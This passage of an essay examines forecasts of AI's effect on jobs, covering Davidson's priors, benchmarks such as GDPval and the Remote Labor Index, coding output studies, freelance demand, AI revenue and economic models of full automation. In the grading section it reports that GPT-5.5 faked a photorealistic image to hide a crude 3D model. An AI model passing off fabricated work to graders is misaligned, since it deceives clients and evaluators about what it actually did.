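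Laplace's rule, 1/(*n* + 2), would have given researchers a 50 percent chance of success in their very first year. That is absurd for something so hard. Davidson replaced it with a first-year chance based on how often people had achieved comparable things, such as other ambitious goals of scientific fields and proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. His central figure was 1 in 300. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year is then

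*1/(300 + n)*

The "semi-informative" in the title means that he used this much outside information and deliberately little else. In 2026, after 70 years, the formula gives 1 in 370, or about 0.3 percent a year. Over the next 20 years this adds up to 5 percent. The starting figure matters a great deal:

| Chance in the first year | Chance of success in the 20 years after 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 22% |
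| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Counting each year as one trial ignores how much more research people now do. Davidson also ran a version in which a trial is a 1 percent increase in all the research done so far. If researchers double that total over the next 20 years, that counts as about 70 trials instead of 20. With the other numbers unchanged, a rough calculation raises the chance from 5 percent to 16. Combining several versions, he put the chance of human-level AI at about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

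Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to this style of forecast in 2010, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He argued that people who disagree about the future compare it with different sets of past cases, and then have no way to decide whose set is right. The table partly supports his objection, because the first-year chance depends on which achievements count as comparable, and lowering it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the answer by a factor of six.

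The assumption of a constant chance per trial is also doubtful, because it suits a single discovery and not the many small improvements that Hanson expects. The method also ignores all evidence of what AI can do. The formula would give nearly the same answer in 2026 as in 1990, though machines can now write working programs and hold a conversation. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence of that kind. If METR's measurements are even roughly right, Davidson's figures should be much higher.

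The same approach can estimate how soon another AI boom might start, in the usual sense of rising capability, investment and expectations. There have been three booms in about 70 years if the present one continues that of the 2010s, and four if it is separate. The chance of a new boom starting within any 20-year period is 58 percent at the rate of three and 68 percent at the rate of four. If the present boom also ends without mass job loss, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 20 percent chance of causing it on the count of three, and 17 percent on the count of four. On either count, the chance that the next boom both starts within a given 20-year period and causes mass job loss is then about 11 percent. Like Davidson's figures, this estimate does not account for growing capability.

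## What AI has done at work so far

Estimates based on past booms leave out what AI can already do, and the evidence on that varies widely with what is measured. AI often matches an expert on single office tasks. It has multiplied the amount of code that programmers at software firms write, but has increased the number of products they release much less. Its effects are still hard to find in national statistics.

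### Office tasks

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), measures AI on paid office work using 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The team chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the largest total pay in nine big sectors of the American economy. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task requires a finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet, and takes an expert seven hours on average.

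For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's product with a professional's without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. They judged 47.6 percent of the products from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, to be at least as good as the professional's. This is close to parity, since two equally good workers would each score 50 percent or a little more.

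A firm would still need the expert, who did better on slightly more than half of the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a routine in which experts try the AI first and do the task themselves if the result isn't good enough. Suppose checking takes an hour and the AI succeeds on half of the seven-hour tasks. The expert then spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours on each, a saving of 36 percent, which is somewhat more than the 27 percent Acemoglu assumed.

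GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work hard. Each request contains everything the AI needs to know, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. Models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. No task involves talking to colleagues or using a firm's own software.

OpenAI's models improved roughly in a straight line on GDPval between GPT-4o and GPT-5, so newer ones have very probably passed 50 percent, but OpenAI's recent launches do little to confirm this. The company reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. In November it said that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 6.2 points over its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That gain is hard to interpret without the predecessor's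 score.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a second test, came out in the same month as GDPval and had very different results. The researchers, in a study run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly found through the platform Upwork, and gave AI agents the same briefs and files. The 240 projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few had taken more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

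Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5 percent, or about six projects. At the freelancers' prices it would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, so it mostly succeeded at cheaper projects.

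Many of the failures were crude. Nearly 18 percent of the AI products had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 36 percent were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94 percent of the time, but chance alone could produce agreement that high when nearly every product fails. Two evaluators who each accepted one product in 40 at random would agree 95 percent of the time.

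The automation rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, less than eight months after the benchmark's release. (The Decoder reported an earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5.) With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 15.8 percent by about five points either way, which is much too little to explain the rise.

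Some of the improvement came from a better set-up. The original agents could spend at most $30 on each project. The newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 shared this set-up except for the budget, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from the models.

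Fable 5 may still be too expensive to try on the typical project. If it succeeds 15.8 percent of the time on $200 projects, a client saves an average of about $32 per attempt, before subtracting the cost of running the model and the time spent checking the work. An attempt that used a quarter of the $150 budget would cost $37.50, which is more than the average saving. This could change quickly, because newer models get similar results for much less money.

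The scores are also old. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists no model newer than Fable 5, which Anthropic had announced by June 2026. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* rates the benchmark "Not enough info", so its quality is uncertain even though its scores are precise.

### Why one score was twenty times the other

Experts rated the best models near parity with professionals on GDPval, while GPT-5 automated 1.7 percent of the work in the other test. GPT-5 was evaluated on both, so the difference lies in the tests. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Language models are best at these tasks. To produce a floor plan or an animation, an agent has to operate professional software, look at the result and spot errors, and the agents of 2025 often failed to notice even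 an empty file.

The grading standards also differ. GDPval's experts choose between an AI's work and a professional's without knowing which is which, so an AI can do well against a professional who did unusually poor work. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators compare the AI's work with a reference they know a professional made, and they give no credit for work that comes close but that no client would accept.

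When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken people, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. This result fits poorly with forecasts based on time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder. Models still can't do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, yet they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The pattern is consistent with the view that AI lacks particular abilities. But the score rose sixfold in under a year while companies kept improving the same broad kind of model, so at least some of the missing abilities didn't need a further breakthrough.

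Automated grading can make AI seem more capable than it is. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its average score for older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 18.8 percent, while human evaluators had given them 6.3 and 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open its actual 3D model to find that it was crude. Companies that train or test their AI on scores from other AI could easily overestimate it in the same way.

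Grading rules also account for much of the difference in scores between newer tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, and 15 percent on the legal test Harvey LAB-AA, according to Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*. The 78.3 percent includes partial credit. On Harvey LAB-AA, a submission must meet every requirement, and a single invented citation reduces its score to zero, according to IBTimes UK.

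| Test | Work | What earns a point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments with several steps | Each part done correctly | 78.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| GDPval | Office tasks with full instructions | An expert rates the product at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept the product | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
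| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal assignments with several documents | The work meets every requirement | 15% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The top of the table is relevant to employers who want AI to write first drafts, and the bottom to those who want it to replace lawyers.

Epoch AI, which runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, has tested the newest models on its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate its jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its index, but none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). These results come from a handful of tasks judged by staff whom the models might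 replace, but those staff know what the work requires better than an outside grader would.

Task scores have risen about as fast as Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument requires, but the best models still do only a minority of complete projects well enough for a client to pay for the work. The scores give almost no support to the prediction that AI would stall in 2025 or 2026.

### More code, a few more products

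Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so their work is the best place to see whether AI's success on tasks leads to more output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on the work of 170,000 developers (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2025). They estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of Python functions in the United States.

Some firms have gone much further. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that required them to double their output. The company met its target as measured by *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code. These rose to 2.09 times the earlier level, and AI came to write about 90 percent of all pull requests.

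The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 (presumably it also had more developers), but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. AI-written changes were larger and took 22 percent longer to go from proposal to completion.

The company kept up mainly by letting more changes skip human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Since the total number of pull requests had more than tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI-written changes were accepted as often as the others, but acceptance is weak evidence of quality if the reviewer is often another AI. If some of those changes cause faults later, fixing them will offset part of the gain.

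Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for the same pattern across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Using records of each developer's AI tools, they compared developers who took up a tool with similar ones who had not. *Commits*, or saved changes to code, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line as the programmer types. They rose by 140 percent in total once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and by 180 percent with agents that work alone.

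Much less of this reached users. With all three kinds of tool, Demirer and colleagues found that the number of projects rose by 50 percent and the number of releases by 30 percent. They also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. They think this is because people still do the slow steps between writing code and releasing a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of only 0.25, so human effort limits output.

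A rough calculation shows how tight that limit is. Let *C* be the amount of coding and *H* the human work of deciding, checking and releasing, both equal to 1 before AI. With an elasticity of 0.25, a standard formula for output is

*releases = (a × C^−3 + (1 − a) × H^−3)^(−1/3)*

where *a* is the weight on coding. Setting *a* to 0.57 reproduces the finding that 180 percent more coding gives 30 percent more releases. An unlimited amount of coding would then raise releases by only 33 percent, so better coding tools have almost nothing left to add. But if AI also doubled the amount of checking and releasing that gets done, releases would rise to 2.3 times their original number.

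The company that let AI review AI-written code matters for the forecast. If automated review works, the bottleneck that keeps AI at the scale of software is already easing at some firms. If firms later have to bring people back to repair the damage, the 30 percent may be close to the limit for this generation of tools. No published evidence yet shows which is happening.

Demirer and colleagues' usage figures probably slightly understate how useful AI is. People have limited time for apps, so more apps may not increase total use, and firms write a lot of software that never appears in a marketplace. Even so, a near-tripling of code that yields 30 percent more releases looks much more like Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast than like the start of a takeoff.

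### Work that clients no longer buy

Freelance markets can react to AI faster than firms, because a client who can do a job with ChatGPT doesn't post it, and doesn't have to reorganise a department or dismiss anyone. If organisational delay is the main limit on AI's effects, those effects should appear early in freelance markets.

AI has already affected work, though estimates of how much vary. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They found that demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). A freelancer's education, job history and client ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. Clients seem to be paying less attention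 to skill where AI has made adequate work easy to get.

虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports much larger falls, based on a count by the data firm Vollna. New writing projects on Upwork fell by 32 percent and translation projects by 20 percent. But postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, and by 19.1 percent across the whole market in the first half of 2026. Some of the decline may have nothing to do with AI, so the 7 percent is probably closer to AI's effect, at least up to early 2026.

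Upwork said in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, and AI fails at most of the projects in that test, so clients are dropping jobs of roughly the size that AI usually can't do there. Part of the explanation is that the dropped jobs include writing and translation, which suit AI better than the animation in the test. Clients may also accept work that a professional evaluator would reject, if it is free and takes only a minute. A test that requires professional quality would then miss some of the displacement.

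AI also creates freelance work. 虎嗅网 reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in a year, though average earnings per contract fell by 13 percent. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork from November 2026, finds larger budgets and more work in AI-related projects. Both companies have a reason to publish good news about freelancing. Still, the two findings may not conflict, because "AI-related" covers much more than producing images and text.

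This evidence suggests that AI can displace paid work within about three years where buyers can use the tool directly. That supports Kokotajlo and Lifland against the claim that adoption always takes decades. The support is weaker than it seems, because most people work for an employer and do jobs that involve many tasks.

### Firms, profits and productivity

The share of all American firms that use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If that pace of six points a year continued, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. American factories took about two decades to go from 5 percent electric power to half. This comparison exaggerates how much faster AI is spreading, because a bakery that writes its advertisements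 with ChatGPT counts as an adopter, while the factory figure is the share of power that came from electricity.

Large firms are ahead in adopting AI agents. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This could be the early part of a productivity J-curve or a sign that many of the agents are of little use. Another year or two of the survey should help show which explanation is right.

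National productivity data don't yet distinguish between them either, because the recent improvement disappears after CSIS's adjustments. A simple calculation suggests that AI's contribution should still be small. Narayanan estimated that people use generative AI in no more than 3.5 percent of working hours. If it saves them about a quarter of their time in those hours, output rises by about 1 percent in total. That is roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year over the four years since ChatGPT's release, which ordinary revisions to the statistics could hide. The figure for hours predates the latest agents, so the true effect may be larger, but the productivity data don't show whether AI has transformed the economy.

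### The gap among young workers

The most disputed evidence that AI is displacing workers concerns people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", doesn't present the gap as the start of mass unemployment.

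AI is a plausible cause. Junior staff often do the well-specified tasks on which GDPval finds AI nearly as good as an expert, while senior staff do more of the work that requires knowledge of the firm. Employers can also stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so the youngest workers would be affected first.

Lambert and Schindler attribute the gap to remote work instead. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that consist of reading and writing on a computer are both exposed to AI and easy to do from home. If firms became less willing to hire beginners they can't train in person, young people's employment would fall in much the same occupations, even without AI.

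Freelancing offers a partial test, because people on Upwork already worked remotely before ChatGPT. 虎嗅网 reports that entry-level projects fell from nearly 15 percent of all projects in 2024 to under 9 percent in 2025, and that their number fell 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026. A shift to remote work can't easily explain that decline. But clients don't train freelancers, so these data can't show how much of the gap among employees comes from remote work. A better test would compare jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do.

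Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect would be modest compared with these forecasts. If the group made up 2 percent of all jobs, a 19 percent shortfall would be about 0.4 percent of employment. The 41 percent fall in programming jobs before 2018 brought no lasting rise in unemployment. The gap best supports an effect on the scale of software's. It would start to support broad automation if it spread to workers in their thirties and forties, who do more of the work that is still difficult for AI.

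### What AI companies earn

AI companies' revenue shows what customers will pay for and is harder to dispute than benchmark results, but the available data are poor. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Both 2026 figures are unaudited and annualized, which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing company will have earned much less than that over the past year.

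If their sales figures are taken at face value, OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about $135 billion a year. That is 17 percent of what American businesses invest in software, and less than half a percent of American GDP. Both companies also sell to consumers and to customers in other countries, and their share of worldwide software spending would be smaller.

| Growth in revenue | When the two companies would pass $782 billion a year |
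|---|---|
| Threefold a year, as AI companies have managed recently | Spring 2028 |
| Twofold a year | Spring 2029 |
| 1.5-fold a year | Early 2031 |

Reaching the size of American software investment would therefore not be extraordinary, so a forecaster who expects an effect the size of software's has to expect growth to slow sharply around that point. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis give a reason it might. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where better AI is worth a great deal, such as chip design, finance and software. On their own test of such work, the best model scored only 12 percent in early November. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, added that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2.

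Revenue is also a bad measure of how much work AI does, because prices vary so much. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5.2 cost about $60 per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher and cost less than $3. If AI did a tenth of the work in GDPval's 44 occupations, its sellers would earn $100 billion a year by charging a third of the wages they replaced, but only $15 billion by charging a twentieth. Strong competition could therefore keep revenue low even while AI took over a lot of work. Revenue could also be high while AI took over little work, since much of today's revenue comes from people who use AI to do more of the same job.

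Revenue is the evidence least favourable to Hanson's view so far. He expected customers to pay little, and they are paying more than a hundred times the $1 billion in his bet. A bust is still possible, because revenue can grow and still be too low to justify the spending on data centres.

### Readings that would count against each view

The same few measures can count as evidence against each of the four views, if its supporters accept them in advance. The levels below are judgements, and a single bad year should not count for much.

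| View | What would count against it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| This boom will fall short like earlier ones | AI revenue passes software investment and keeps growing, and jobs exposed to AI shrink for workers of all ages | Revenue at about a sixth of software investment; a clear gap only for ages 22–25 |
| AI will matter about as much as software | Software releases grow nearly as fast as code, and national productivity grows well above 3 percent a year for several years | Releases up 30 percent, code up 180; productivity growth of about 2.5 percent |
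| This boom will run on to labour replacement | The Remote Labor Index stays below half until 2029 although models keep improving on tests that a computer can score | 15.8 percent, up from 2.5 in under eight months |
| Replacement needs a further breakthrough | Models that don't learn after release meet employers' standards across most of a job, including its longest and most visual parts | None of six models met Epoch's standard |

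If ordinary language models scored 80 percent on the Remote Labor Index in 2027, the case that automating computer work requires a further breakthrough would be very weak, though robots could still need one. Hanson and Narayanan could both accept that score and still expect little change in employment for years. The evidence would count against both their views only if firms bought the work that the models can do and few of the people who used to do it had jobs with any employer.

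## Whether more capable AI would displace labour across the economy

If an AI boom produces machines that can do most of today's paid work, and firms buy them, the people who did that work might move to other jobs, which might pay better or worse. Economists mostly study this with the same simple model, in which the economy is a set of tasks and machines take over some of them, but they reach very different conclusions.

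### An economy with 100 tasks

Imagine an economy with 100 tasks and 100 workers, one on each task. People need some of everything, so plenty of one task is a poor replacement for a shortage of another, and the elasticity of substitution is below 1. If it is 0.5, the rule for output is

*output = 1 ÷ (average over all tasks of 1/amount done)*

The same calculation gives a driver's average speed over a journey with legs of equal length. Going even faster on the motorway raises her average only a little if she still crawls through every town. At the start, the amount of each task is 1, so output is 1.

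Machines then take over half the tasks and do them in unlimited amounts. Those 50 tasks now add nothing to the average, like legs of the journey that take no time. The other 50 add 1 each, so the average is 0.5 and output is 2, assuming the displaced workers stay on the automated tasks and produce nothing useful. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has two workers and adds only 0.5, so the average is 0.25 and output is 4.

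| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if displaced workers stay put | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

If *s* is the share of tasks that machines do, the two columns are 1/(1 − *s*) and 1/(1 − *s*)². When workers move, output quadruples each time the remaining tasks halve, so raising the machines' share from 98 to 99 percent multiplies output by as much as raising it from zero to 50 percent.

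Because unlimited machine work is free, all income goes to workers. A worker on one of the remaining tasks earns four times as much as before when machines do half the tasks, and 100 times as much when they do 90 percent. Displaced workers who move to the remaining tasks don't lower wages there, because each extra worker adds as much output as the last. Those who can't do the remaining tasks earn nothing. Automating 90 percent of tasks could therefore make everyone rich or leave nine in ten workers without an income, depending on whether displaced workers can do the tasks that remain.

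The exact multiples shouldn't be taken seriously, because they depend heavily on the elasticity. At 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI and human effort in software, output rises to 2.5 and 22 times its original level when workers move, instead of 4 and 100 times. At 0.8, it rises to 32 and 100,000 times. At 1 or above, unlimited amounts of a single task would make output unlimited, but computers have provided almost unlimited arithmetic without having that effect.

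### When machines are scarce

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work with a limited supply of machines, each of which produces as much as a worker on any task it can do. With ten machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.5, their formula gives these results:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
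| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because machines make the economy more productive, then fall because too many workers compete for too few tasks. People earn more than machines only while there are more than *s*/(1 − *s*) machines per worker, where *s* is the share of tasks machines can do. That threshold is one machine per worker when machines can do half the tasks, nine at 90 percent, and 99 at 99 percent. With fewer machines, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, for the same pay.

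As long as some tasks remain for workers, building more machines can reverse the fall in wages. If AI suddenly raised the share of automated tasks from 80 to 95 percent, the wage in this example would drop from 3.7 to 1. Once the economy had 50 machines per worker instead of ten, the wage would rise to 5.9. Korinek and Suh simulate a burst like this, in which AI might quickly take over office work but leave a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse and later recover, but workers who retire before the recovery would not benefit from it.

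The model also treats workers as interchangeable. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson describe two occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers over about four decades. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them the complex problems, which fewer people could handle. The clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their numbers fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the difficult parts of their job, such as tracking and pricing, and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13 percent and their numbers rose 175 percent. So the tasks left to people after automation pay well only if few people can do them.

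### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". In an interview that McDowell (2026) introduced for Stanford's business school, he described a chain of 20 links. If machines make 17 of them infinitely strong, the chain is still only as strong as the other three. Jones can use about 100 million times as many transistors as a 1970s computer chip had, but he guessed that he is only perhaps twice as productive, because he still has to decide which data to use and which theory to test. His experience fits the 100-task example well, since output there doubles when machines take over just 29 percent of the tasks and workers move to the rest.

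Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. To gauge the likely pace, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study the history of American industries and estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. In many of their model's scenarios, growth eventually passes 30 percent a year, but Jones said the acceleration is barely noticeable for about 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their paper as projecting output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

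Growth can still be fast despite weak links. With an elasticity of 0.5 and plenty of machines, the economy grows 2 percent a year if the number of tasks not yet automated halves every 70 years, and 15 percent a year if it halves every ten. So the forecast depends mostly on the pace of automation, and past automation is a poor guide if AI takes over AI research, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts 30 percent or more by then, because the blogger expects automation sooner. Jones is more open to fast growth than the simulations suggest, and said in the interview that he saw no reason why growth couldn't be significantly faster within 25 years.

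### Physical limits

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, divide the economy into intelligence tasks and physical tasks. AI can expand intelligence tasks as fast as computing grows, but buildings, vehicles and manual labour increase slowly, so each addition of intelligence is worth less than the one before. They call this intelligence saturation. For example, a delivery firm with perfect route planning still needs vans. Marinescu has warned that wage growth may slow once AI has taken over about a third of cognitive tasks, according to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*.

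On Greenberg's podcast, in *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), Korinek estimates that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive work. If AI did unlimited amounts of that work and nothing else, output in the 100-task model would rise once, by 11 to 25 percent if displaced workers did not move to other tasks and by 23 to 56 percent if they did. That is far more than Acemoglu's ten-year estimate, but most people would still be working.

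This limit lasts only until machines can also do physical work and build more machines. Natural resources would then be the obvious constraint, but Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, doubt that they would limit growth soon. Payments for resources make up less than 5 percent of income, and people use less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the earth's surface. In their model, if resources kept a 5 percent share and machines did all the work, technical progress of 1 percent a year would produce 20 percent annual growth, compared with 1.5 percent when people are needed. Physical limits are therefore a good reason to expect a delay after AI masters office work, and its length depends on how soon robots can do physical work.

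### When machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh find that full automation brings wages down to what a machine earns, however much people save and invest. They simulate full automation within five years and within 20, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for AI to reach human level. In these simulations, output grows up to about ten times as fast as usual and wages collapse. But if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages may rise forever.

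In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic on economics, works out what sets the wage after full automation. He assumes that enough computing can do any job, but that computing is always scarce enough to have a price. If replacing an accountant takes computing that could otherwise produce $20 worth of goods an hour, she can earn at most $20 an hour. When the economy has ten times as much computing, it produces roughly ten times as much, but her maximum wage is still $20. Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero as computing grows.

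Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that existing computers can together perform about 10²¹, enough to match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. His source for the computers dates from 2023. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year from then, like the supply of AI chips, it will match the brains of America's 163 million workers between about 2029 and 2033. If AI could do every job by then and needed as much computing as a brain, labour's share would be at most half, and at most 9 percent about two years later. Nobody knows how much computing AI would need to do a person's job, so the dates are only illustrative.

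Yet Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. The same reasoning explains why cheaper computing need not make workers poorer. If AI got cheaper at every task, the most an accountant could charge would fall, but so would the prices of what she buys.

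Restrepo's result largely agrees with Korinek and Suh's, though the two seem to conflict. Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computing at all, and in Korinek and Suh's table wages are also the same at 100 percent automation as at zero. Today's workers already benefit from a lot of machinery. If today's economy were at 50 percent in that table, full automation would cut wages by 70 percent, back to their level at zero.

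The zone without AI would also need equipment, land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if these are scarce, though he expects AI to expand their supply. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, people work with equipment in one sector while robots work alone in another. When robots improve, investors build robots instead of equipment for people. If equipment earns a third of the income in the human sector, doubling the robots' efficiency eventually cuts wages by 29 percent. Wages grow only if productivity in the human sector rises more than half as fast as robots improve.

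### The assumption behind the disagreement

These economists mostly disagree about whether any task the economy can't do without will stay beyond machines, and for how long.

| Economists | What machines can't do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | A shrinking set of weak links, probably for decades | They can rise, because people do the scarce tasks |
| Kording and Marinescu | Enough physical work to hold back growth | Their growth may slow after AI takes over a third of cognitive tasks |
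| Korinek and Suh, with full automation | Nothing | They rise, then collapse |
| Restrepo | Nothing | They stay below the cost of the computing that would replace a worker |

As long as only people can do some essential task, production requires both people and machines. Once machines can do every essential task, an employer can always use more machines instead of a person. A low elasticity of substitution between *tasks* then no longer protects wages. For example, a car still needs both wheels and an engine, but machines can make both.

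In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share of income falls once the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers passes 1, but wages fall only once it passes about 3. Between those values, workers earn more because total income grows by enough to offset their smaller share. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence that wages are about to fall.

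### New tasks

People who expect human work to survive often point out that new technology has always created new jobs. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021) measured this using the index that US Census staff use to classify the occupations people write on their forms. The index lists roughly 30,000 job titles, and staff add one when they notice people reporting a job that no existing title fits. "Mental-health counselor" was added in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. According to Autor and Thompson, about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

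That much new work took 78 years to appear. At the same pace, about 21 percent of workers would be in new specialties after 20 years. If machines took over half of today's work in those 20 years, new work would have to appear more than twice as fast to make up for it. Autor and colleagues also found that new titles appear where inventions add to what an occupation can produce, not where they automate its tasks, and AI does some of each. Since 1980, new work has mostly been in well-paid professions, which include much of the office work that AI does best.

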